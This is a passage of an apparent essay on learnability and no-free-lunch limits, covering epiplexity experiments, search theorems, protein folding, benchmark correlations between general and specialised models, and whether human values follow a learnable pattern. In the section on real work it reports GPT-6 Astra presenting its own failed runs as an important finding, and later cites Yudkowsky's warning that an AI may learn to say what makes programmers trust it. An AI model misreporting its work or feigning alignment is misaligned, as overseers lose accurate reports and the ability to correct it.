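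Nobody can search through all programs, so the experiments use neural networks. The simpler estimate adds up how far a network's loss is above its final value at each token during training. For example, if the loss falls steadily from 5 bits per token to 3 over a million tokens, it averages 1 bit above its final value, so the estimate is a million bits. A more rigorous method takes two to ten times as long and usually gives a figure several times smaller, though the two methods rank datasets in largely the same order. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) adds that both methods require too much computation to guide a network's training from one batch to the next.

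In one experiment, Finzi and colleagues gave networks a random starting row of 64 cells, each on or off, that changes step by step according to a fixed rule. The networks had to predict the row 48 steps later. The experiment compared three rules, which are about equally short and take the same amount of computation to run.

| Rule | A cell's next state | Apparent randomness | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
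| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour | Low | Low |
| 30 | Its left neighbour's state, reversed if the cell itself or its right neighbour is on | Very high | Almost none |
| 54 | Its own state, reversed if at least one neighbour is on | Medium | High |

Rule 15 only shifts and reverses the pattern, so the networks learned it almost at once. On rule 30 they made no progress. Rule 54 produces shapes that travel and collide in regular ways, and the networks kept improving as they learned more about them.

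In another test, the networks had to predict the result of four steps of rule 30 with some of the starting cells hidden. The computing power they needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as one would expect if they were trying every possibility. The same approach to a 128-bit key would mean trying 2¹²⁸ candidates.

More computing power can also reduce epiplexity. On rule 54, epiplexity at first rose with computing power, as the networks learned more of the shapes. It dropped sharply once a network had enough to run the rule one step at a time, because the rule is much shorter than a description of its effects. Finzi and colleagues expect such drops to be uncommon with natural data.

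The order of the data also matters. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on records of chess games, with either the moves or the final position first. Putting the position first makes the data harder to predict, because the network has to infer the moves that led to it, but it produced higher epiplexity. After further training, both kinds of network were equally good at chess puzzles, but those trained with the position first were clearly better at judging which side was winning. In a comparison of text, chess games and small images, text had the highest epiplexity and images the lowest. More than 99 per cent of the information in the images was noise, such as exact pixel values. Finzi and colleagues suggest that the high epiplexity of text helps explain why training on it improves performance on so many other tasks, though they warn that high epiplexity does not guarantee that the structure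 is useful for any particular task.

Another gap in the definition is that it limits how long the best program may run but not how long it takes to find. Given enough examples of one particular parity function, the best program lists the relevant inputs, so the definition counts that list as structure even if gradient descent could never find it. The estimates include the computation used in training, so they would leave the list out. The estimates are therefore more relevant than the definition to questions about real learners.

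### Search when simple functions are likelier

In search, a short description of the function may help little, even with unlimited computing power. The original search theorem weights all functions equally. Everitt and colleagues instead use the universal distribution, a simplicity prior obtained by running random coin flips as a program on a universal computer. They consider this weighting more natural if some unknown program generated the function. They score a method by the number of checks it needs to find the maximum.

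The first result is that some search methods do better than others when the set of points is large enough. The shuffling condition fails even for functions that are 1 at a single point, the needle, and 0 everywhere else. A needle at the first point has a short description however many points there are, but with a million points, some other positions take at least 19 bits to describe.

Everitt and colleagues then prove two limits on the advantage. The first applies to any search method that a computer can run. A short program can simulate the method on every possible function and output one on which the method finds the maximum only at its last check. The program's length depends on the length of the search method but not on the number of points. This function therefore has at least some fixed probability c, and with N points the average number of checks is at least cN. This limit is very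 weak. For a method with a 100-bit description, c is around 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the limit exceeds one check only with more than about 10³⁰ points.

The second limit covers every method, including those that no computer could run. If the needle is equally likely to be anywhere, every method needs (N + 1)/2 checks on average, as in the earlier case of a single 1 among 1,000 points. But needle functions are simple. Among a million points, 20 bits are enough to give the needle's position, so the universal distribution assigns each needle function a probability of at least a constant times 2⁻²⁰. Since 2⁻²⁰ is about one in a million, this is roughly the constant times the probability each would have under an even spread. The average number of checks is therefore at least c′(N + 1)/2, where c′ is a different constant that does not depend on N. If c′ were one in a thousand, a search through a million points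 would take at least 500 checks on average, and a search through a billion points at least 500,000.

Everitt and colleagues call the advantage "quite small, at least asymptotically", meaning that no method can beat random search by more than a constant factor as N grows. But that factor could be a thousand or a million, which would matter greatly in practice. The average can also hide good typical performance. A method that needs 20 checks on 99.9 per cent of functions and 500,000 on the rest averages about 520. The score also counts only the exact maximum, while someone looking for a drug might accept one that is very good but not the best.

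Droste, Jansen and Wegener reached a similar conclusion in 2002 without using the universal distribution. Their "almost no free lunch" theorem shows that for every function on which a search method does well, there are many nearly identical functions, hardly more complicated, on which it does badly. Suppose a method checks 1,000 of a million points. At least one point has no more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of being checked. Making that point the new maximum changes a single value and adds about 20 bits to the function's description, but the method will almost always miss it.

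The universal distribution helps much more with predicting sequences than with search. Suppose a predictor reads the values of a needle function in order, over a million points. If it treats every position of the needle as equally likely, it loses only about 20 bits in total, because it expects a 0 nearly every time and is nearly always right. A searcher on the same function needs about 500,000 checks, because it has to find the one value that is hard to predict. Everitt and colleagues add that a searcher's choices determine what it observes, so it must balance learning about the function against checking the most promising points. It also has only finitely many points on which to use what it learns, while a predictor may face an endless sequence.

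### Hard problems with easy instances

Optimists reply that real problems are seldom the hardest of their kind. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving every instance would also give a fast method for every problem whose answers are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. According to Arbital, though, real-life data often contain regularities that make the problem much easier, approximate answers may be good enough, and people can sometimes restrict themselves to the cases they can solve.

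For example, dividing parcels between two vans so that both carry exactly the same weight is NP-hard if the weights can be arbitrarily long numbers. But if there are 100 parcels and each weighs a whole number of kilograms, up to 50, a table of the possible totals has at most about 5,000 entries and gives the exact answer. The problem is even easier if the two loads can differ by a few kilograms.

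This reply does not apply to encryption. An NP-hard problem can be easy in most instances, because NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, but a cipher has to be hard to break for almost every key.

### Protein folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. In simplified models, finding the shape with the lowest energy is NP-hard. If each link in a chain of 100 could take three positions, the chain would have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible shapes. Yet many natural proteins fold in less than a second. No known physical process solves NP-hard problems quickly, so Arbital concludes that some chains must settle into shapes that do not have the lowest possible energy. A living thing needs only chains that reliably reach the same working shape, and evolution has kept those. Biologists therefore want to know which shape one of these chains settles into, which can be much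 easier than finding the lowest-energy shape of an arbitrary chain.

Evolution has also left evidence of how proteins fold. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a matching mutation in the other. Comparing the same protein across many species can therefore reveal which parts of the chain lie close together. AlphaFold, Google's prediction system, learned from such comparisons and from known structures. Quanta Magazine's *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn’t End It* (2024) describes it as the biggest AI breakthrough in science up to that time. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) reports that a later system, ESMFold2, has produced an open atlas that greatly enlarges the known range of proteins.

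The leading systems still rely on this evidence. Researchers compare methods every two years in a contest called CASP, most recently in Rome in November 2026. A team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including predicting the shapes of single proteins and immune complexes (several molecules bound together). According to *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026), the team's system draws on additional evolutionary information, runs several prediction programs side by side and selects the best of their candidate structures.

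*Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) shows how much such information helps. In it, 12 general-purpose coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs) had to predict protein structures from the previous CASP contest without help from specialised neural networks. On a scale where 100 is a near-perfect match, the best agent, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 56.9 with access to databases of known sequences and structures and 24.1 without it. With the databases, the agents came close to AlphaFold 3 when a similar structure was already known, but scored less than half as much as AlphaFold 3 when a search found none. AlphaFold must therefore have learned more than how to copy known shapes.

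The agents also had software that estimates a structure's energy from physics, but using it to choose the better of two attempts was hardly more accurate than guessing. General-purpose agents thus still do badly when they have neither related proteins nor known structures to work from. The success of specialised systems on natural proteins is little evidence of how well anyone could predict the shape of a random chain that evolution never selected.

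## Whether one general system can match specialised ones

General-purpose AI systems now write software, do mathematics and design proteins, so researchers can check whether breadth makes them perform worse. Goldfeder and colleagues expect that it does, because they think a system with finite resources does best by concentrating on a few tasks. They also predict that competition will remove broad systems, because users will ignore an AI that is too expensive, unreliable or inaccurate for the jobs that matter to them.

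People who think real problems share a lot of structure expect training on one task to improve performance on others. But suppose a general system gets the same total amount of training as a specialist and uses half of it on other tasks. To match the specialist, that half must improve performance on the specialist's task at least as much as more training on the task itself would have. This is unlikely while the specialist still has plenty to learn from its own data. It becomes plausible once those data run out, because the specialist then gains nothing useful from more training.

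### Whether scores on different tests rise together

If breadth were costly, one might expect models that are good at mathematics to be worse at coding. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, collects scores from many benchmarks (standard tests) and combines them into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which they applied to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It predicts the score of model m on benchmark b as

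score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The S-shaped function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 per cent. If α_b is 1, a model with a capability of 2 should score 73 per cent on a benchmark of difficulty 1 and 27 per cent on one of difficulty 3. A model with a capability of 3 should score 88 and 50 per cent on the same benchmarks. The formula predicts that the more capable model will score higher on every benchmark, so any special strengths appear as prediction errors.

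Those errors were fairly small. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for 81 per cent of the variation on average. Epoch AI also compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models. The median correlation was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same field and 0.68 for two in different fields, such as mathematics and coding.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because they mix old models with new ones. Suppose two models from 2024 score 20 and 30 in mathematics but 30 and 20 in coding, and two from 2026 score 80 and 90 in mathematics but 90 and 80 in coding. Within each year, the model that is better at mathematics is worse at coding, but the rank correlation across all four models is 0.6 because the newer models beat the older ones at both. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about benchmarks that span many years. Goldfeder and colleagues are talking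 about fixed resources, but developers have spent far more on each generation, so scores could rise together even if every model faced a strict trade-off.

The index is also a poor guide to specialised models. *Frontier Lag* (2026) quotes Epoch AI's caveat that narrow models "may receive low ECI scores, despite being very capable within their domain". A program that only designs proteins cannot take a coding test, so the correlations mostly compare general models with one another. Each benchmark also exists because someone thought it worth building, so even a perfect correlation would be evidence of useful breadth, not of universal intelligence.

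### One ability or many

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI looked for the weighted sums of benchmark scores that best captured the differences between models. The best sum gave every benchmark a positive weight and captured about half of the variation. The second captured much less and was only borderline significant. Models that ranked high on it were good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks, but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI named it "Claudiness" because the top five were all versions of Anthropic's model Claude.

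The post offers two explanations for the large general component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, and scores rise together only because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The post cites the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models did not also become exceptional at mathematics.

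Researchers also disagree on how many abilities the scores reflect. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, Burnell and colleagues found three in 2023 (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić found a single general factor in the same year.

Differences between companies persist in 2026. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index. On the software version it scored 164, 3 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, while the gap between GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the main index was 4 points. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, but they rated it bad at software engineering.

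So companies specialise to some extent, but the gaps are modest. They could reflect what each company chose to train on as easily as a limit on what one model can hold.

### Training on one subject and testing on another

Experiments that give a model extra training on one subject and then test it on others are more informative, because they remove the effect of better and bigger models. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) gave a language model with seven billion weights extra training on logic puzzles only, with no mathematics problems. They then measured the share of very hard mathematics problems that it solved at least once in 32 attempts. Training the model to copy worked solutions to puzzles raised this share by 7 percentage points. Reinforcement learning, in which the model tries puzzles and training strengthens whatever led to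 correct answers, added 6 more. The complete recipe raised the share from 16 to 36 per cent.

Training on one subject may help with another but not the other way round. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), researchers trained a smaller model separately on mathematics, science, logic and puzzles. All four kinds of training improved its mathematics, and training on other subjects somewhat improved its science. But it hardly improved at logic or puzzles unless it trained on them directly.

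One explanation is that a language model's original training text already included a great deal of mathematics, and that practice at reasoning about any subject helps the model use this knowledge better. *When Domains Interact* describes the effect as activating an ability. If that is right, the gains are real but depend on broad earlier training, and they do not show that a model could learn mathematics from puzzles alone.

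Other results give less support to the idea of a single underlying ability. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes giving two models, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, identical mathematics training. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Adding code to Qwen3's training made it better at coding but not at tasks in general. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) finds that reinforcement learning on mathematics damages other skills less than training a model to copy worked solutions does, though the gains outside mathematics are small with either method.

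The clearest trade-off appeared when Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Calpha*, trained a general language model to produce protein structures. Its accuracy on 350 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell from 77.4 to 70.3 per cent, or 25 fewer correct answers. Goldfeder and colleagues would predict this drop, but it has two possible causes, and we can't tell from the drop alone which one was responsible. The network may have lacked room for both skills, which would be a disadvantage of breadth itself. Or the new training may have overwritten old knowledge that the network had room to keep. Overwriting comes from learning subjects one after another, and developers can try to reduce it by mixing old material into the new training.

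### Protein design

Protein design allows a direct comparison, because specialised models for it have existed for years. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (24 November 2026) reports that the company's general models can design proteins by reasoning and writing code. In the main laboratory test, GPT-6.2 designed small proteins meant to attach to five target proteins, a common first step towards a drug. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and selected candidates. A partner company, Onava, made and tested 322 of them, and 35 (10.9 per cent) attached to their targets.

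The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised model, reported 19 per cent. But that figure and GPT-6.2's 10.9 per cent come from separate experiments, and results vary a lot between targets. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) lists 18 of the 35 successes for one target and only one for another. Specialised models also contributed to the work, so 10.9 per cent is an uncertain measure of GPT-6.2's own ability.

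In a second experiment the models rewrote parts of existing antibodies. For six small antibodies, 128 of 182 new sequences (70 per cent) attached to the target, and for five antibodies used as treatments, 179 of 272 did (66 per cent). These rates are much higher, but the models started from antibodies that already worked.

OpenAI also compared its models with specialists on computer benchmarks, without making the proteins:

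| Task | OpenAI's models | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Building a protein around a required fragment | 43.7% (internal research model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Designing a protein with a given overall fold | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Predicting how a small molecule attaches to a protein | 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |

GPT-6.2 itself scored slightly below RFdiffusion on the first of these tasks, so the model that beat RFdiffusion is one the public cannot use. OpenAI acknowledges that its models may have memorised some of the test material. The models are also still weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence, a weakness Zheng also found when testing coding agents. RFdiffusion dates from 2023, so a model that beats it may not beat the best specialised system of 2026.

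None of this tests the claim about fixed resources, because GPT-6 almost certainly took far more computing power to train than RFdiffusion did. But it is relevant to the prediction about competition. A company that trains one model for law, software and biology can spread the cost over all its customers, while the developer of a protein model has to recover its costs from biologists. A general model can therefore be better value for customers even if it learns each task inefficiently.

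General models are also spreading into other work on proteins. *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* (2026) reports that leading models did surprisingly well at identifying the working parts of a protein from its sequence alone, but it does not compare them with specialised methods. *AMix-2* (2026) presents a single model of proteins and text, meant to replace separate models for separate protein tasks. It is broader than most protein models but narrower than GPT-6.

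### Mathematics and games

In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts of AI-written mathematics. They are strong evidence of what AI can do in mathematics, but weaker evidence about whether a general system can match a specialised one. To test that, someone would have to give a system trained only for mathematics the same problems and the same amount of computing power.

In games, general models can be compared with people who have practised one game for years. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report results from Slay the Spire, a strategy game in which players build a deck of cards. Within six months, leading models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90 per cent of runs at the lowest difficulty. At the highest difficulty, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 17 per cent, while top human players win an estimated 85 per cent.

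The original game is almost ten years old, so the models could have learned about it from their training text. Researchers therefore tested them on the sequel, which came out in 2026. At the sequel's highest difficulty, which is easier than the original's, GPT-6 Astra won 35 per cent of runs, compared with about 95 per cent for top players. Some of the models' ability clearly carries over to a newer game, but they remain far behind human specialists.

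### Performance on real work

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model received roughly the background a new employee would get and had one attempt at each task. The researchers graded the results by the standard they apply to colleagues, with 100 per cent meaning they would be happy to hand the task over. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65 per cent.

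The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 per cent of runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level at the top of the index, but Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher on Epoch AI's tasks. No model met the standard for employees on any task. Two models with the same overall capability score can therefore differ a lot in how useful they are to a particular employer. Some of the gap could be luck, since there were so few tasks and they all came from one organisation.

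The finding that every model failed every task also depends partly on which tasks were kept. Hong and colleagues had removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If researchers drop tasks once AI can do them, the remaining tasks will always be ones that it fails.

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) reached a similar view by trying a single model. He defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer, and thinks Fable 5.2 almost qualifies. He asked it to recreate a notoriously difficult literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. It produced a website covering 35 major works, which Mollick thinks would have taken people months, and he found no major errors. But the first version was joyless and the second childish.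 Fable 5.2 fixed each problem within minutes after he pointed it out, but noticed none of them itself.

Such unevenness counts against the idea that one ability governs everything. It is much weaker evidence that specialised models perform better, because these tests did not compare them with the general models. The general models were weak in judgement and taste, and it is far from obvious that a model trained only on experiments, or only on websites, would have more of either.

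### General systems that use specialised tools

A general model that can run a chess engine will play as well as the engine. Whether this counts as a general system matching a specialised one depends on the purpose of the comparison. There is no reason to forbid the engine if the goal is only to get good moves, but a test of how much chess the model learned in training has to forbid it.

Many of the best results come from such combinations. Specialised models helped GPT-6.2 with its small proteins, and the model in *Calpha* uses a pretrained structure program to produce a protein's shape. General models can also write their own tools. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's model proposed ways two proteins might fit together for one target protein, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes and amino acids that would support those arrangements. This is a small version of what Byrnes meant when he asked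 whether one system could build a system for each job.

Goldfeder and colleagues could cite these combinations as support for their view, since they favour systems made of specialised parts. But some part of the system has to understand the request, choose the right tool and notice when the tool's output is wrong. In late 2026 that part is usually a general language model, and Epoch AI's tests suggest that it is least reliable at noticing mistakes.

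## Whether human values follow a learnable pattern

Even if the physical world is orderly enough for one system to learn much of it, human values may not be. The things people care about grew out of accidents of evolution, culture and upbringing, not from a few laws like those that govern the motions of planets. If a learner can't find a pattern in them from a realistic number of examples, an AI could become expert in every science and still misjudge what people want from it.

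### Complexity and fragility of value

In *Complexity of value*, an article last edited in 2016, Yudkowsky makes the best-known case for treating values as an exception. He starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures value for their own sake, including life, health, pleasure, truth, beauty, love, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. Thinkers have often tried to reduce such lists to one principle, as Jeremy Bentham did with pleasure, and Yudkowsky thinks all these attempts fail. A machine whose only goal was happiness might give people some freedom, because freedom tends to make them happier. But it would instead keep a large number of brains in permanent bliss if that produced more happiness.

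Yudkowsky thinks factual reasoning has a simple core that human values lack. The core is to prefer hypotheses that are simpler and that match the evidence. Evolution selected our ancestors for finding fruit trees and noticing when other people plotted against them, and the same core later allowed people to discover general relativity. In his view, values have many independent parts, so an AI that gives good answers to moral problems A, B and C may give a bad answer to an unfamiliar problem D.

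Yudkowsky also holds that value is fragile: a description of human values that omits one small part could lead to a world worth nothing, rather than one worth slightly less. LessWrong's *Complexity of value*, an older version of the article, compares this to dialling nine of a phone number's ten digits correctly, which does not reach someone 90 per cent similar to your friend. In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, he imagines a mind that has nearly every human value but lacks boredom, and so replays a single ideal experience until the end of time.

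The phone number comparison fits only some errors. Neighbouring numbers belong to unrelated people, but a society that cared about novelty 5 per cent less than ours would look much like ours. Yudkowsky accepts that many errors would be survivable and claims only that several would be fatal. A learner that gets 95 per cent of the description right may still make one of the fatal errors in the remaining 5 per cent.

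His argument that no short principle will ever replace the list is weaker. He points out that fewer than 1 in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes can be compressed to 990 bytes. (The true share is below 1 in 2⁷⁹, because ten bytes are 80 bits.) But this count applies to values only if they resemble a randomly chosen string. Nearly all possible labellings of a set of photographs are also incompressible, but Goldblum and colleagues found that the actual labels compress well. Philosophers' repeated failure to find a single principle is better evidence, but they were looking for something that fits in a sentence or a page, so their failure does not rule out a description the length of a book.

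### With and without data about people

Yudkowsky defines his thesis for an AI that its makers must finish "without further looking at humans". The older LessWrong page omits this condition and says only that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity. Without the condition, readers can easily mistake the claim that values need a long description for the different claim that they are hard to learn.

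Suppose V is a full description of human values and D is a large body of data about people, such as everything they have written. K(V) is the Kolmogorov complexity of V, and K(V|D) is its complexity when the program that produces V can read D. K(V|D) can be much smaller than K(V). For example, no simple rule generates the street map of Paris, so a program that prints the map without any input must be long, but a program that can read satellite photographs of the city could be much shorter.

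A large K(V) means that programmers should not try to write values down by hand, but it does not determine how much a learner needs beyond the data. Yudkowsky wrote that specifying "worthwhile happiness" would be at least as hard as hand-coding a rule that recognises pictures of cats, which he called impossible. Neural networks learn that rule from labelled photographs, although programmers still cannot write it.

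Yudkowsky illustrates how many separate facts "worthwhile happiness" involves by imagining an AI that keeps proposing the wrong thing. It first suggests filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some explanation it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person in a perfect simulation, surrounded by imaginary friends. Each correction contains something the AI could not have worked out from the earlier ones. A current language model would almost certainly reject the wired-up brain without any correction, because its training text includes many people's objections to that idea. The example is therefore evidence that K(V) is large, but it provides little evidence about K(V|D). Experiments are needed to determine how accurately such models predict human judgments in general.

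A small K(V|D) would not guarantee success either. Yudkowsky notes that if the full description is 1,000 bytes long, the labelled examples may never include the cases that would determine 50 of those bytes. Fifty bytes are 400 bits, so up to 2⁴⁰⁰ descriptions could fit the examples. The learner's inductive bias then determines which one it learns, much as the networks trained on coloured digits learned to use the colour. A short program may also be useless in practice. Yudkowsky describes one that finds human values by re-running evolution and discarding a hundred billion intelligent species until one resembles us. He excludes such programs from his thesis because nobody could run them and running them would be monstrous.

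Yudkowsky's contrast between facts and values is also flawed. Preferring simple hypotheses that fit the evidence is a method, and it doesn't contain any particular fact, such as the capital of France. What people value is a fact about them, so the same method applies. Yudkowsky's position allows for this, because he denies only that there is a simple "non-meta" solution, and a procedure for learning values from people would be a meta one. However, mistakes about values can be harder to detect. An engineer with a wrong theory of rockets sees the rocket crash, whereas an AI with a wrong theory of values may get no sign of the error until somebody objects. Learning what people value also would not necessarily make an AI pursue it. Yudkowsky warns that an AI that seems to produce correct moral answers from no identifiable source has more likely learned to say what makes its programmers trust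 it.

### The argument from the genome

Some people hope to show that the complexity of human values is limited by pointing to how little a person inherits. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The heritability of human values* argues that genes cannot list everything an adult likes, because humans have about 25,000 genes and the brain has about 100 trillion connections. The commenter guesses that describing our inborn reward system would take thousands of lines of code, while describing an adult's desires would take millions or billions.

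The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters. Each is one of four, so it takes two bits to store, and the whole genome takes 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. Storing a single bit for each connection in the brain would take about 16,000 times as much. Most of what distinguishes an adult brain from a randomly connected one must therefore come from experience, through a learning process that the genome can specify.

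Values could still be complex, since the genome gives only an upper limit, and 775 megabytes is 775,000 times the length of Yudkowsky's 1,000-byte example. The argument bears mainly on K(V|D), because it suggests that values have a fairly short description for someone who already has a human's experiences. A language model is instead trained on what people wrote about hunger and grief. It has none of the inborn circuits that made those things matter to the writers, so part of what the genome contributes may be missing from the text.

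Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, reaches a similar conclusion in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), but his argument relies on where concepts are encoded, not on size. If engineers want an AI to value trees, they can expect it to form a concept of a tree during training, but they cannot wire a reward to that concept in advance because they do not know which part of the network will encode it. Turner argues that the genome can wire up a detector for cute faces, because signals from the eyes arrive at a predictable place, but that it faces the same difficulty as the engineers with concepts the brain learns later, such as death, cheating or family.

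Turner considers the reply that every brain might put its concepts in roughly the same places. People born blind count against this, because their brains develop a very different layout and they still care about other people. He infers that relatively simple inborn circuits, together with learning, produce the whole range of human values. By August 2022 he thought there was about a 3 per cent chance that the genome has access to several interesting mental events.

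Commenters on the post thought the genome could get around the obstacle. One pointed out that animals regulated hunger and sought mates long before they had large brains, so evolution needed only to connect the new learning system to the old bodily signals. Another proposed that a crude inborn detector can become linked to the right concept early in life, as in imprinting, where a duckling follows the first large moving thing it sees. The detector can be simpler than the concept because it only has to pick out the mother more often than anything else, though it fails if the duckling sees a farmer first.

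Both sides of this exchange give some support to the idea that human values are learnable, at least for a learner with a human brain and a human childhood. If Turner is right, simple machinery and ordinary experience are enough to produce rich values. His critics' view implies that a rough pointer can pick out a complicated concept the learner has already formed.

### Whether moral judgment follows principles

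Philosophers argued about whether anyone could write down morality long before AI made the question practical. In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), John McDowell held that a good person's moral outlook cannot be turned into rules, because however carefully people write their rules, applying them mechanically will sometimes seem wrong to those same people. Jonathan Dancy defends a stronger view, moral particularism, on which sound moral judgment does not depend on principles at all, because a consideration that favours an act in one case may count for nothing, or against it, in another. For example, if you borrow a book from a friend, you normally have a reason to return it to her. But if you learn that she stole it from a library, Dancy thinks that having borrowed it no longer gives you any reason to return it to her.

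The limits on induction listed in *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) include the no-free-lunch theorems and the thesis that morals cannot be codified. The paper marks the theorems as proved and the thesis as unproved.

In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied to the particularists that nobody could learn the word "wrong" if wrong acts had no pattern in their non-moral features. A child hears people call a finite number of acts wrong and then applies the word to new acts, mostly in agreement with other speakers. Two acts that are alike in every non-moral respect cannot differ in whether they are wrong, so the word's correct use must depend somehow on non-moral features. Without a pattern in those features, the cases a child had met would be no guide to the next one.

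The no-free-lunch argument also works in reverse. If a coin flip decided whether each act was right or wrong, two people who had learned from different examples would agree on about 50 of the next 100 acts they judged. People often agree on far more than that, at least about everyday cases of theft or cruelty, so their judgments must follow some pattern.

The same reply works against Yao (2025). *The Alignment Trap* argues that machine learning can never produce a perfectly safe system. A rule such as "avoid harm" applies in countless contexts, so Yao claims that teaching it would take a comprehensive set of examples, which only someone who already had the complete rule could supply. If that were so, no child could learn what "harm" means. Learners often generalise from incomplete examples, and they succeed when their bias suits the pattern. This does not answer Yao's demand for a guarantee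 in every context, but people do not meet that demand either.

Particularists can answer that they never denied every kind of pattern. McDowell thought that the acts we call cruel may have nothing in common that an outsider could describe in non-moral terms, and that only someone who shares the concern behind the word can see why they belong together. On this view, people learn morality by coming to see cases as others do, and what they learn cannot be written as a finite set of principles.

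Jackson, Pettit and Smith have a good answer to part of this. A child's eyes and ears supply only non-moral information, so a brain that sorts new cases must compute its verdicts from non-moral features. Those features therefore contain a pattern, whether or not anyone can put it into words. The remaining disagreement is about the pattern's length and form. Nobody can state the rule for recognising cats in a page of principles, but a network with millions of weights contains one, and moral judgment could be the same. If so, particularists would be right that principles can't capture moral judgment, but wrong if they concluded that it can't be learned.

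The learnability argument also has a gap, because agreement among people may come from the learners as much as from the cases. In the modulo 19 example, nearly everyone extends the three observations to f(0) = 0 because they share a bias, although the data fit every other answer equally well. Two children with similar brains may also extend the word "wrong" in the same way because both find the same extension natural. Jackson, Pettit and Smith's argument shows that morality has a pattern human learners can find, but a learner with a different bias might continue the same examples differently.

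### Whether other minds would find the category natural

John Wentworth, the alignment researcher who wrote *The Telephone Theorem*, has proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is that most of the detail in any part of the world has no effect far away, and a short summary captures nearly everything that does. For a gas, pressure and temperature are such a summary. Wentworth expects many kinds of mind to learn roughly the same summaries because they help with prediction, and he thinks most ordinary human concepts, such as "tree", are summaries of this kind.

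He later made the idea more exact with natural latents. A natural latent is a quantity that explains how the parts of a system are related, so the parts are nearly independent once you know it. You can also work it out from the system when some parts are missing. The bias of a coin is an example. Once you know it, earlier tosses do not help you predict later ones, and any 500 of a thousand tosses are usually enough to estimate it to within about four percentage points. Two observers who saw different halves of the data would arrive at the same quantity.

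Trees plausibly pass this test, since seeing an oak's leaves helps predict its bark, its acorns and the other oaks in the wood. "Human values" is more doubtful. Frankena's list contains things as different as truth, adventure and a good reputation, and how much someone cares about one does not obviously predict how much they care about the others. The items may belong together only because evolution and culture happened to put them all into one species, in which case a mind that never met people would have no use for the category.

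A concept close to human values should be useful to an AI that learns to predict human text, because what people want explains much of what they write. But "what people want", "what people say they want" and "what people approve of when they see it" agree in most situations, so the AI could learn any one of them. Better prediction may also not be enough to separate what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it.

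Koepke and colleagues found signs that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Their experiments did not test values, but the results are a reason for caution here. If models and people shared the concept of a good life only in broad outline, that would be enough for most purposes, but not if Yudkowsky is right that getting some small details wrong would be fatal.

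### Nayebi's agreement theorems

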